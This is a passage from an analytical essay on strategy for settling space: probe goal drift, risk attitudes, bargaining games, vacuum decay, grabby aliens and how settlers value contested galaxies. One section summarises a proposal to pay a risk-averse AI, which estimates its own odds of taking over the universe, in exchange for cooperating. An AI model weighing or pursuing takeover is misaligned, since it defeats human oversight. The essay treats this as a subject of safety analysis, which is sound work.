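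Shulman thinks a settler can expand first and use the resources later, and expects serious mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. Suppose a probe stores 15 copies of a one-gigabyte instruction, and each bit in each copy has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, the probe compares the copies and restores each bit to the majority value. A bit becomes permanently wrong only if at least eight of its 15 copies flip in the same year. If every star in the reachable universe had a probe storing its instruction this way for 10 billion years, and the copies failed independently, the chance of even one permanently wrong bit anywhere would be about one in 200. The 15 copies would take up 15 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of an exabyte.

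Even if a probe's stored data is perfect, a worn factory can misread the blueprint. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that errors can build up uncontrollably in any self-replicating system whose components have limited accuracy, and offers this as a reason why no alien probes have turned up in the solar system. But this would make expansion as hard for Locusts as for Eudaimonians, so it would favour neither unless the machines failed only at the work that comes after the race.

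Misunderstanding is a more serious danger. A probe that keeps learning may come to interpret "good lives" differently from its makers, even if the stored text never changes. Shulman, like many who write on the subject, treats the goal as a file that an AI can keep separate from the rest of its thinking. Carlsmith doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the ability to pursue them, though he has no worked-out alternative. He also lists indifference to drift as a possible advantage, since an agent that doesn't care what its successors want needn't use resources to keep them loyal. This advantage is negligible if loyalty only requires preserving stored data, but it could be large if loyalty requires constant supervision or rules out more capable designs.

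The risk that probes lose their original goal grows with the number of generations. Suppose each new generation has a 1 percent chance of losing the goal and never recovers it. Armstrong and Sandberg's design needs about three generations, after which 97 percent of the probes still have the goal. In the example of Hanson's frontier, crossing the Milky Way takes a thousand generations, each travelling 100 light years, after which about one probe in 23,000 still has it. To keep the loss over a thousand generations down to 3 percent, the chance per generation has to be about one in 33,000. Expanding first and using the resources later is therefore much safer for settlers who can fly directly to distant galaxies.

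### Which goals can wait

An agent can expand first and use the resources later without losing ground to a rival that has a different use for the same galaxies, provided it cares only about the final state of the universe, doesn't discount the future and trusts its successors to keep its goal. The race may still burn resources, but that hurts both sides. A patient paperclip maker meets these conditions. So does a patient agent that wants as many happy lives as possible whenever they occur, as long as it can store the energy and nobody gets hurt on the way. For some goals, waiting is even an advantage. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic argue that an agent that wants to compute as much as possible should use its energy as late as it can, when the universe is colder.

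If an agent also cares how it expands, it loses something by expanding first and pursuing its other goals later. If it objects to suffering in its machines, or to breaking promises to get ahead, each such act is a loss that nothing it does with the galaxies later can undo. It can still go ahead if it values the galaxies more than it minds the damage. A civilisation that also wants a good life for people already alive has to give up some expansion too, but perhaps very little. The Earth receives only about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation could leave the planet its ordinary sunlight and use the rest for launches.

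Expanding first and using the resources later doesn't work for other agents. If an agent discounts the future at 1 percent a year, anything it postpones for the 130 million years during which home can still help the frontier is worth practically nothing to it. An agent with an absolute rule against causing suffering can't launch machines that might suffer, however many happy lives would follow. An agent that wants the galaxies left as they are might send probes to keep others out, but guarding the galaxies is its only use for them, and that begins when the probes arrive.

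## Risk: when agents with different goals accept different gambles

A patient paperclip maker and a patient agent that wants happy lives can both expand first and use the galaxies later. They may still expand differently if one accepts gambles that the other refuses.

Suppose an agent can have one cluster of galaxies for certain, or a 1 percent chance of a thousand clusters and otherwise nothing. If its value is linear in the number of clusters it holds, the gamble is worth ten clusters on average, so it gambles. Now suppose its value is *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the number of clusters. The sure cluster gives it half the maximum value. A 1 percent chance of nearly the maximum is worth about a fiftieth as much, so it takes the sure cluster. The linear agent would gamble at any chance above 0.1 percent, while the bounded agent would need a chance above 50.05 percent.

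This calculation depends on how an agent's value rises with resources, not on whether the agent wants paperclips or happy lives. Two agents that both want happy lives will choose differently if one's value rises linearly with resources and the other's is bounded. An agent that values paperclips linearly will make the same choices as one that values happy lives linearly.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) bases a safety proposal on this difference. In its example, an AI that wants paperclips thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If it values paperclips linearly, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. If the value it places on additional paperclips levels off quickly enough, an offer of about $394 would work, provided it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay. But an even more cautious AI would rather take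 a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 than work for a 51 percent chance of $394, so caution doesn't always make an agent cooperative.

### When bounded agents gamble

Bounded agents still take some gambles, depending on where their value levels off. One of Forethought's example AIs is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50 percent chance of $2,001, but it prefers a 51 percent chance of about $4 million to a 50 percent chance of the universe. Similarly, an agent whose value levels off only after a million clusters would choose the 1 percent chance of a thousand clusters.

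An agent's choice can also depend on what it already owns. If it values *x* clusters at *x*/(*x* + 1) and has 109, it is exactly indifferent between one more for certain and a 1 percent chance of a thousand more. With more than 109, it gambles, because losing the bet barely affects it. Forethought recommends a different curve, 1 − e^(−*αw*), where *w* is wealth and *α* sets the degree of caution. An agent with this curve makes the same choices between gambles however rich it becomes.

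A linear agent is willing to stake everything. Suppose it owns one galaxy and can repeatedly bet all it has, with a 51 percent chance of doubling it and a 49 percent chance of losing it. Each bet raises its average holdings by 2 percent, so it keeps betting. Thirty-four wins in a row would give it 17 billion galaxies, most of those in reach, but the chance of that is about one in 9 billion. After 34 bets it would own about two galaxies on average, but it would almost certainly have lost everything.

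Wei Dai thinks value could even grow faster than resources if settlers use black holes to get rid of waste heat. An agent whose value grew with the square of its resources would accept a double-or-nothing bet with any chance of winning above 25 percent.

### Why caution hardly matters for separate probes

Hanson argues that caution makes little difference to how a lineage sends out its seeds, because accidents to widely separated seeds are mostly independent and many seeds carry the same instructions. Even a very cautious lineage should therefore treat the risk to any single seed almost as a linear agent would.

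Suppose the bounded agent from the opening example faces the same choice a thousand times, with a separate draw each time. If it always takes the sure cluster, it ends with a thousand clusters. If it always gambles, it wins ten thousand on average, and the chance that it wins nothing is only about one in 23,000. Always gambling leaves it less than a fifth as far below its maximum value as always taking the sure cluster. It does even better if it takes the sure cluster a few times as insurance and gambles on the rest.

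If a single draw decides all thousand gambles, the agent has to choose between a thousand clusters for certain and a 1 percent chance of a million. It refuses the gamble, while a linear agent accepts it. Hanson concedes that his argument is weaker for risks that affect large regions together, such as a gamma-ray burst (an intense flash of radiation from deep space) or a collision with settlers from another origin, and he left these out of his model. A design flaw is another such risk, because a self-replicating probe passes it on to its copies.

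Hanson also found a case where averages mislead even if each seed survives or fails independently. In the earlier example of his frontier, a million seeds leave each oasis and one survives a flight of 100 light years. If the colony aims 200 light years out instead, the chance that any seed arrives is only one in a million. A survivor could then grow a million seeds, so the average number of seeds at that distance is one, the same as after two shorter hops. A settler that looked only at averages would choose the long flight if the nearer oases were even slightly crowded, and would then choose a longer one for the same reason. If every settler reasoned this way, no seed would ever land. Hanson concludes that settlers can't be indifferent to risk if the loss rate is exactly constant.

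### The button game

Some gambles also put a rival's prospects at stake. Wei Dai devised a small game to show how caring about those prospects can be a disadvantage. At most one of its two players, A and B, can win.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first. It can press a button, pass or surrender. If it presses, the game ends, with a 60 percent chance that A wins and a 40 percent chance that both lose. If it surrenders, B wins. If it passes, B gets the same three options, and B's button gives B a 60 percent chance of winning. If B also passes, each has an even chance.

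A has to start by working out what B would do. If B gets the button, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can now compare its own options:

- Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- Passing lets B press, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A.
- Surrendering is worth 2.

A surrenders. Nobody presses the button, and B wins because A knows that B would have pressed.

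A can't copy this strategy. If A threatened to press unless B gave up, B would have no reason to believe it, since A prefers surrendering to pressing. Even if B did believe it, the threat wouldn't deter B, which gets nothing whether A wins or both lose.

The result depends on how much A values B's victory. If that value were less than 1.8, A would press. The table shows the result of each pairing when a "caring" player has A's payoffs and an "indifferent" player has B's.

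| First player | Second player | What happens | Chance that both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | Caring | Both pass, and each has an even chance | 0 |
| Caring | Indifferent | The first player surrenders | 0 |
| Indifferent | Caring | The first player presses | 40% |
| Indifferent | Indifferent | The first player presses | 40% |

Two caring players do best, averaging 2.5 each. An indifferent player does better than a caring opponent whether it moves first or second.

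Wei Dai used the game to answer Ryan Greenblatt, who expected settlers to negotiate rather than burn resources in a race. In the game, nobody takes risks or wastes resources, but the careful player still loses, so easy negotiation doesn't guarantee a fair split.

### Is the contest really like this?

Greenblatt's position is that most contests are close to constant-sum for agents who care mainly about long-run resources. The button game is far from constant-sum, because the two values add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. A also values B's victory unusually highly. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people would probably get very little from one full of paperclips, so B's victory might be worth 0.1 to A instead of 2. With that payoff, A would press the button instead of surrendering, which removes B's advantage but leaves a 40 percent chance of ruin.

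The reply works better if no such button exists. Wei Dai thinks something like it probably will exist, since a large war could destroy much of what the parties are competing for, and that possibility alone lets some of them make a threat that others can't. Christiano includes a related danger under recklessness, in which an agent might commit to a course that strengthens its bargaining position but could sacrifice part of the universe.

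Being small can lead a group to accept a risk of extinction, as indifference to extinction can. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's essay, points out that small groups have less reason to help prevent extinction but benefit just as much when larger groups prevent it. Suppose a dangerous shortcut wins a group an extra 0.5 percent of the universe but has a 1 percent chance of destroying everything. A group that expects 1 percent of the universe raises its expected share to almost 1.5 percent by taking the shortcut. A group that expects 60 percent would lower its expected share to 59.9 percent, so it refuses, even if both groups value resources linearly and want the same thing.

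In Taylor's theorem, a majority protects itself by splitting into small groups that copy the minority. That would be disastrous here, because if a hundred equal groups all took the shortcut, their gains would cancel out and the chance that anything survived would be about 37 percent.

### Vacuum decay

Greenblatt's own example of an exception is vacuum decay. Physicists think of empty space as the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill it. If a lower state exists, the present one is only metastable, meaning it lasts until something pushes a small region over the barrier between the two states. A bubble of the new state would then grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

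Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 researchers about this and got 20 answers. On average, respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8 percent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. On the second question, eleven respondents said 0 percent, several of them because they thought the hot early universe or a later natural event would already have triggered decay. Five said between 90 and 100 percent, on the grounds that a determined civilisation could eventually do anything physics allows. Stone and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have lowered their estimates for fear of causing alarm about particle colliders.

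*Destroying the universe*, a post on the physics of vacuum decay, puts the chance that the vacuum is metastable at around 90 percent and the chance that a galactic civilisation could trigger its decay at around 25 percent. One method would take less than a kilojoule, but it would require bringing an enormous number of Higgs particles together in an exact pattern, and no known technique comes close to that. Another would use tiny black holes, which might require engineering on the scale of a galaxy to make. If so, the danger would come long after settlement begins.

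By then, many settlers could each trigger decay. Hanson's averaging would work in reverse, with each additional independent settler raising the risk instead of limiting losses, because any one of them could destroy the rest. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* therefore argues that spreading out doesn't make a civilisation safe. If 100,000 independent settlements each had a one in 100,000 chance of triggering decay, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent.

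A reply to that post points out that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light can't all be caught, so a disaster might destroy most of the future's value but not all of it. But a bubble that started at home even 100 million years after launch would still overtake probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed, just as a signal from home could.

*Destroying the universe* models what happens if settlers expand at the speed of light and each galaxy has some small chance of immediately triggering decay when it is settled. The galaxies that survive are mostly near the frontier, because a bubble that starts behind them can't catch up. With 20 billion galaxies, about 64 percent survive if the chance per galaxy is one in 2 billion, about 12 percent if it is one in 200 million, and about 1 percent if it is one in 20 million. The post concludes that a completely hands-off approach to settling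 space would be unwise.

Vacuum decay would also break the link between resources and influence that the constant-sum view depends on. A group with a thousandth of the universe could threaten all of it, if others believed it would carry out the threat.

### When ruin is not the worst outcome

For a paperclip maker, the worst possible universe has no paperclips, so an empty universe is no worse than one full of other agents' projects. Many people would rank a universe full of suffering below an empty one, so they can lose more by expanding than they put in. If an agent thinks a galaxy of misery is as bad as a galaxy of happiness is good, it should launch only if it thinks happiness is the more likely result. If it counts misery ten times as heavily, it should be more than about 91 percent sure of happiness. A paperclip maker that values each extra paperclip equally would launch at almost any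 chance of success.

Such an agent also plays the button game differently. Suppose it values its own victory at 3, ruin at 0 and B's victory at −2, because B would fill the universe with misery. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering −2, so it presses. It would press even if the button were certain to destroy everything, so other players have good reason to believe its threats, and a caring rival might surrender to it. An agent that cares a great deal about others can therefore also have B's advantage, if it considers some outcomes worse than ruin.

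### Launching before thinking

Leaving early is also a gamble for an agent that doesn't yet know what it wants, because it may later regret the instructions it gave its probes. But in the race described earlier between two groups that start ten light years apart, leaving a year late cuts a group's share of the galaxies from 50 to 45 percent, and leaving five years late cuts it to 25 percent.

A linear agent should therefore spend a year thinking only if doing so raises its chance of using its galaxies well by more than a ninth, for example from 80 percent to above 89 percent. Thinking for five years is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance, which is impossible if the chance is already above 50 percent.

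If an agent's value is *R*/(*R* + 1), where *R* is its number of galaxies, then getting 5 billion galaxies instead of 10 billion lowers that value by only about one ten-billionth of the maximum. The agent should take the five years if they raise its chance of using the galaxies well by more than that.

An agent that dreads its rival's plans has to count the galaxies the rival gains while it waits. Suppose the agent has linear value, thinks a galaxy held by the rival is as bad as one it uses well itself is good, and expects its own mistakes to leave galaxies empty. Waiting five years gives the rival another quarter of the galaxies and leaves the agent with only a quarter to use well. Even if five years of thought would turn certain failure into certain success, waiting would be no better than launching on time, so the agent should launch on time however unsure it is of its goal.

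## Rivals, alien civilizations and simple life

Reaching a galaxy early matters only if the first settler can keep it. A settler might have to defend its territory against a group from its own planet or against aliens, and some of the places it wants may already be inhabited.

### Taking a place from someone who holds it

Sandberg's scorched-earth threat, in which a defender uses up a star system rather than lose it, deters only invaders that want the system's resources. That could leave many other invaders undeterred.

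Suppose an attack uses resources worth a tenth of a star system, and the defender destroys the system before losing it. An invader that wanted only the system has lost that tenth. But if the invader thinks the defender's use of the system is as bad as its own use would be good, ending that use is worth a whole system to it, for a net gain of nine tenths of a system.

Whether a defender can believably threaten to burn its system's resources also depends on its goals. Once it is clearly losing, it must choose between an empty system and one that the invader runs. If it sees some value in the invader's plans, it will prefer to hand the system over, and an invader that knows this has no reason to believe the threat. Wei Dai's caring player surrendered for much the same reason. A paperclip maker and an agent that wants happy lives can threaten each other more believably, since neither loses anything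 by burning what the other would take.

Destroying a place is also easier than capturing it, because the attacker doesn't have to brake. A 5-kilogram probe that hits a planet at 99 percent of light speed releases as much energy as a 650-megaton bomb. A defender could respond by living in many small habitats and scattering dust in the probe's path. These defenses might work well against a few probes but badly against millions.

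In a 2018 article for Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Settlers on different worlds would grow apart until they could no longer understand or trust each other. Each would arm itself, and its neighbours would take this as preparation for an attack. A common government could stop this arms race, but communication would be too slow, since a message even to the nearby planet Gliese 581 d takes 20 years. Deterrence would fail because a victim with countless neighbours couldn't tell who had attacked it. Torres adds that defences have often lagged behind weapons, and that even a short gap might be disastrous.

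*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a published reply to Torres, argues that whoever defends a planetary system has an advantage of several orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and concentration of force, and that robbery makes little sense while billions of stars are undefended. The reply allows for two exceptions. One is a huge gap in technology, described as possible between humans and aliens but very unlikely between two human groups. The other is attackers who want to spread an ideology, though they would probably find it easier to send transmissions than armies.

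By the reply's own account, nobody has made a serious strategic study of interstellar war, so "orders of magnitude" is a judgement and not a result. The point about undefended stars also gets weaker as settlement continues, and it no longer applies once none of those stars are left.

Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that war in space favours the defender, and their confidence surprises him. A commenter on his talk put the chance of defence dominance, where holding a settled place takes far fewer resources than seizing it, at "perhaps like 80%". The commenter concluded that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. This estimate treats the other 20 percent of cases as a total loss, and it leaves out whatever the locusts claim first, which defence dominance would help them keep.

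Assadi uses the Andamanese as an example of strong defence protecting a way of life. They were hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean that farmers couldn't reach. In tens of billions of years, cosmic expansion might protect groups of galaxies in the same way, by cutting them off from each other. He thinks it's unclear whether technology will favour defence before then, and says the problem returns every time civilizations from two different planets meet.

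### Aliens that expand

A settler may not be the only one expanding. The physicist S. Jay Olson has modeled how common expanding civilizations can be, given that none has reached us. He estimated their speed from the fact that we don't see their territory in the sky, and how often they appear by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical time for civilizations that go on to expand. In *Estimates for the Number of Visible Galaxy-Spanning Civilizations and the Cosmological Expansion of Life* (2017), he found that in nearly all plausible scenarios the nearest one we could see is at a cosmological distance, far beyond our own cluster of galaxies.

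*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach with a simpler model. It starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Going from dead matter to a technological civilization may take several hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally need far longer than a planet lasts. The chance that a planet completes *n* hard steps by time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ, so with six hard steps, a planet that has ten times as long has a million times the chance. Since small stars shine much longer than the Sun, most civilizations should appear long after now. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent should, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

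They explain our earliness by proposing a deadline. "Grabby" civilizations spread in every direction at the same steady speed, visibly change the places they take, and prevent civilizations like ours from arising there. They stop only where they meet each other. Anyone who finds the universe around them empty must have appeared before grabby civilizations filled it.

The model needs only three numbers:

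- The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history. Hard steps should be evenly spaced on average, and so should the time left over at the end. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of roughly 5.4 billion, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared within about 0.4 billion years, which suggests about twelve. They use six as a middle value.
- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from our own date, as in Olson's work.
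- The speed comes from the empty sky. If aliens expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive just behind the first light from their territory, so almost nobody gets to see them coming. At a third of light speed, most civilizations like ours would see huge alien regions. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby aliens travel at more than half the speed of light.

On these estimates, grabby aliens already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each civilization will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The model does not specify whether the two would fight or keep a peaceful border.

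If this is right, a settler from Earth should expect far less territory than it would without rivals. By the same count, the reachable universe holds about 38 billion galaxies, so even the largest of these territories is less than a thousandth of it.

But alien rivals hardly change the case for waiting. If two civilizations expand towards each other at nearly light speed and one leaves a year late, the border moves half a light year towards the late one. A territory of 100,000 galaxies has a radius of about 230 million light years, so with rivals on all sides, a year's delay loses one part in 150 million of it. For 30 million galaxies, the loss is about one part in a billion. These losses are 5 to 40 times the loss from cosmic expansion alone, yet 10,000 years of reflection would still lose no more than 0.007 percent of the territory. A rival that starts only ten light years away is a much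 better reason to hurry.

A settler whose ships fly at 98 percent of light speed while its neighbours' fly at 99 percent loses about 1.5 percent of its territory. Even with the smaller territory, it would be worth waiting two million years for the faster ships.

The model depends heavily on treating our date as a fair sample. Hanson and colleagues argue that this works even if humanity never expands, just as someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping. The model's inference from an empty-looking sky is more vulnerable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without leaving signs that telescopes would pick up, in which case an empty-looking sky would be much weaker evidence about whether anyone is expanding. Hanson and colleagues also consider this possibility. Their speed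 estimate would then have nothing to support it, and astronomers might instead look for faint circular borders in the sky.

### How far to aim

Sandberg's rule for choosing targets when aliens might reach them first is to concentrate on those about as far away as neighbouring rivals are from each other. If rivals appear at random with an average density of *λ* per unit of volume, each has a volume of about 1/*λ* to itself, so that distance is roughly *λ*^(−1/3). Closer targets are probably free, but there are few of them, and more distant ones will probably be taken by the time a probe arrives.

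If there is one rival per cube a billion light years on a side, the distance between neighboring rivals is a billion light years. If rivals are eight times as common, that distance halves. The territory sizes that Hanson and colleagues estimate correspond to distances between about 370 million and 2.5 billion light years. If rivals are so rare that the nearest is probably outside the reachable universe, a settler can ignore them.

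Nobody knows *λ*, even roughly. If a settler considers every order of magnitude equally likely for it, Sandberg's calculation gives each doubling of distance the same priority, out to the edge of the reachable universe.

Like Sandberg's other results, this one applies to an agent that wants to claim as much as possible before anyone else does. It assumes that a galaxy controlled by aliens is entirely lost to that agent.

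### What a place is worth if others would take it

Suppose a settler is deciding whether to claim a site, and there is a chance *q* that somebody else will take it otherwise. Let *V* be the value of the site if the settler uses it, and *W* the value that the settler places on the other party's use of it. Claiming the site is then worth

*V* − *qW*.

If *V* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, the value of claiming a site depends on what the agent thinks of others' use of it. If the agent sees no value in their use, *W* is 0 and claiming the site is worth 1. If it thinks they would use the site nearly as well as it would, *W* is 0.9 and claiming the site is worth 0.55. If it considers their use as bad as its own is good, *W* is −1 and claiming the site is worth 1.5.

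| How the agent rates others' use (*W*) | Others unlikely to come (*q* = 0.1) | Even chance (*q* = 0.5) | Others certain to come (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as nothing (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly as good as its own (0.9) | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| As bad as its own is good (−1) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Two agents with the same ships and the same use for galaxies could therefore send their probes to different places. An agent that likes its neighbours should prefer sites nobody else will reach, while one that dreads them should go first to the sites they are most likely to take, if it can get there in time. A paperclip maker surrounded by agents that don't make paperclips has no preference between the two kinds of site.

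In the grabby aliens model, somebody eventually takes nearly every site, so *q* is close to 1. A settler that thinks aliens would do about 90% as well as its own descendants then has only about a tenth of the usual reason to expand, so it should accept a much longer delay or a safer, slower plan.

Dread of others can also make an agent expand when it would otherwise stay home. If an agent has no use for distant galaxies, *V* is 0, but with *W* = −1 and *q* = 0.5, a site is still worth 0.5 to it, only because settling there keeps others out.

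These attitudes also affect how many resources a race uses up. In Wei Dai's contest, two players who each own half a galaxy compete for a second galaxy, and each spends a quarter of a galaxy on winning it if neither sees any value in the other's use of it. If each values the other's use at 0.9, where its own use is worth 1, winning is only 0.1 better than losing, and each spends a fortieth of a galaxy. If each values the other's use at −1, each spends everything it has.

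It is hard to say what *W* should be for aliens nobody has met. The reply to Torres points out that if humanity stays home, species with entirely different values will fill the space instead, which might or might not be desirable. It also warns people who worry about suffering that aliens could inflict more of it than humans would. Somebody who considers *W* = 0.9 and *W* = −1 equally likely should use the average, −0.05, and would then value a site almost exactly as if the aliens were going to leave it empty.

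### Planets that already have life

A settler may also find planets with microbes, animals, or a young civilization that can't yet leave home. Agents with different values would treat them very differently.

Some settlers would use a planet of microbes as they would a lifeless one. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that only beings that can suffer or feel pleasure have interests, and on that view microbes have no interests for settlers to consider. Many agents with different values would do the same because they are indifferent to what happens on the planet. By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, an agent indifferent to a region has no reason to spare it.

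Others would leave the planet alone. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the philosopher Paul Taylor argued that every living thing, conscious or not, has a good of its own, and that people have a duty not to interfere with it. Carl Sagan wrote in *Cosmos* (1980) that if there is life on Mars, we should do nothing with Mars, even if the Martians are only microbes. Another argument for staying away is that contact makes civilizations more alike. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes John Smart's theory that advanced civilizations refuse even to send messages, because a message would destroy the variety they value.

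Protecting life can require more than staying away from it. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay has argued that if Mars has native life, people should help it spread, even by changing the planet's climate. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Oscar Horta think we should reduce the suffering of wild animals where we can do so without causing more harm. An agent with their views would have reason to look for planets where animals suffer and to intervene there. The reply to Torres makes the related point that if humans never leave Earth, animals will go on suffering on every other planet that has them.

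A settler can spare a planet with life and lose very little. The Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass and gets almost none of its light, so a settler could take nearly everything in a system like ours without touching the living planet. Looking for life needn't slow the expansion either. In the earlier example of Hanson's frontier, a colony grows for 30 years before it launches, and it could search the system during that time while it builds on lifeless asteroids. The loss is serious only if the settler leaves alone every system that has life. If a tenth of stars have a living planet, it would then give up a tenth of its stars.

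Leaving a planet alone may not save it if another settler will arrive later and use it. An agent that wants the planet to survive therefore has to claim the system and guard it, which means arriving as early as any paperclip maker. An agent that only wants to avoid interfering can fly past.

A settler might also spare a planet of microbes because a civilization could evolve there. The hard-steps model suggests that this is very unlikely. If four hard steps remain, each would take 50 billion years on average, and the planet has 5 billion years left, the chance of completing them all is about one in 260,000. Since a planet is such a small part of its system, a settler that cares about new civilizations might still think it worth sparing.

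Living civilizations are a harder case, because they may also want to expand. Hanson and colleagues use *R* for the number of civilizations that appear for each one that becomes grabby. If *R* is 1,000, about a thousand other civilizations will have appeared in a grabby civilization's territory, some of them long dead. If the settler leaves each of them 100 million stars, about the paper's figure for an average galaxy, it gives up 1 percent of the smallest territory they estimate and 0.003 percent of the largest.

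Most of these decisions can wait until the race is over, since a settler can leave a living planet untouched and decide about it later. But a settler who wants to stop animal suffering can't wait without accepting the suffering that happens in the meantime. That settler would have to leave some helpers behind at each stop, though on Hanson's frontier leaving a small group barely slows a lineage.

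### Civilizations that nobody will ever meet

Some philosophers think a settler should also consider civilizations it can never reach. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced aliens in an infinite universe, inhabitants of other universes, whoever is running a simulation we live in, or gods. He says the observable universe may well contain no such aliens, so the argument relies mostly on possibilities beyond it.

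Bostrom thinks the host may care about regions it doesn't control and may be able to influence them indirectly. It might be able to predict how a distant civilization will behave, and it controls some places that civilization cares about. If it treats those places better when it predicts good behaviour, the civilization has a reason to behave well even if the two never make contact. Members of the host could deal with each other in the same way and arrive at shared norms.

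He also gives moral reasons to follow such norms. He compares our situation to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train. If the other passengers all want the window open, you may have reason to respect that even if you are strong enough to close it. He also argues that the host probably knows much more than we do, including about ethics.

Bostrom's advice is about what kind of superintelligence humanity should build, but it would also affect space settlement. He recommends humility and cooperation, and suspects that a "hard maximizing mindset" may be wrong in itself. The norms might let each civilization use some of its resources as it likes. He suggests keeping options to use resources until we know more about what the host thinks, and doesn't recommend staying home. A settler could therefore claim galaxies at full speed and still follow his advice, as long as it remained willing to change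 how it uses them.

A related argument, evidential cooperation in large worlds, doesn't require a host. In a large enough universe, many agents you will never meet probably reason much as you do. Suppose each can spare something that another cares about, such as a living planet, at a loss of 1 to itself and a gain of 3 to the other. Your decision to spare the planet may be evidence that an agent like you, not necessarily the one you helped, will spare something you care about. Sparing the planet is worthwhile if that evidence raises your estimate of the probability by more than a third.

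Many decision theorists reject this step. On the standard causal theory, you should consider only what your choice causes, and your choice can't affect anyone outside your reach. The argument also works only for agents that care about what happens in distant places. An agent that wants paperclips could benefit from cooperating with distant agents if it wants them to exist anywhere, but not if it wants them only in its own galaxy.

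*What can we say about the cosmic host* raises several doubts about Bostrom's version. His argument assumes that advanced civilizations are rational in a way we would recognise, can coordinate, and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos, and that these preferences bind us and we could discover them. Some civilizations might hide from dangerous neighbours, or not care what happens elsewhere. If one civilization is far stronger than the rest, its rules would be domination rather than norms. Above all, deferring to the host's norms gives a settler little guidance until somebody knows what they are, because a host that wants every galaxy full of life would require the opposite of one that wants most galaxies left alone.

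If the reasons for restraint are prudential, any agent clever enough to see them will follow them, whatever its goals. But Bostrom says that if the reasons are moral, even a superintelligence might ignore them unless it has moral motives. A paperclip maker, for example, could understand the norms and still take the planet.

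## What settled resources are for, and how that changes the expansion

Shulman's argument for expanding first assumes that a settler who reaches a galaxy first and can hold it can wait until the race is over to use it, and that nothing in the race depends on that use. This works for an agent that can use any galaxy, wherever it is, at any time. Other agents need solid matter, need everything in one place, or want the galaxy left alone, and they have to act on these requirements long before the race ends.

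### What counts as a resource

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates how much mass a settler could reach with probes that leave at 99 percent of light speed. Most of that mass is not in stars or planets.

| Kind of matter | Share of the reachable mass |
|---|---|
| Planets and other solid bodies | 0.001% |
| Stars | 0.8% |
| Black holes | 0.02% |
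| Gas inside galaxies | 0.3% |
| Gas between galaxies | 14% |
| Dark matter | 85% |

An agent that wants paperclips could make them from planets first. With more work it could also use stars and gas, because fusing hydrogen into iron releases far more energy than it takes to bend the iron into shape. It can't make paperclips from dark matter, which astronomers know only from its gravity. An agent that wants energy for computers might be able to use dark matter, if it can be turned into radiation, so the two agents would value the same region differently. Both would value the thin gas between galaxies highly, but a settler that wants planets to live on would have no use for it.

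They would also disagree about black holes. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5 percent of the matter going into new stars ends up in black holes, where it can still yield energy but can never become paperclips. A settler could prevent this by adding dust to gas clouds, which makes them cool faster and break up into smaller stars. An agent that wants to compute might prefer more black holes, because they are excellent places to dump waste heat. Heavy stars collapse within a few million years, so the settler faces this choice as soon as it arrives. But in a galaxy that turns one solar mass of gas into stars each year, ignoring the choice for a billion years would lose only about 25 million solar masses, less than a thousandth of the ordinary matter in a galaxy like ours.

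### Sleeping until the universe is cold

For agents that want computation, timing could matter much more. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of the radiation that fills space today, this is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, which means keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running every step backwards. But it still has to correct errors and make blank memory, and both require erasing bits.

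The background radiation cools as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation that an accelerating universe itself produces. The surroundings will get no colder after that, and a joule of energy would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. By their estimate, the mass of the Earth could power more computation in that era than the whole observable universe could today.

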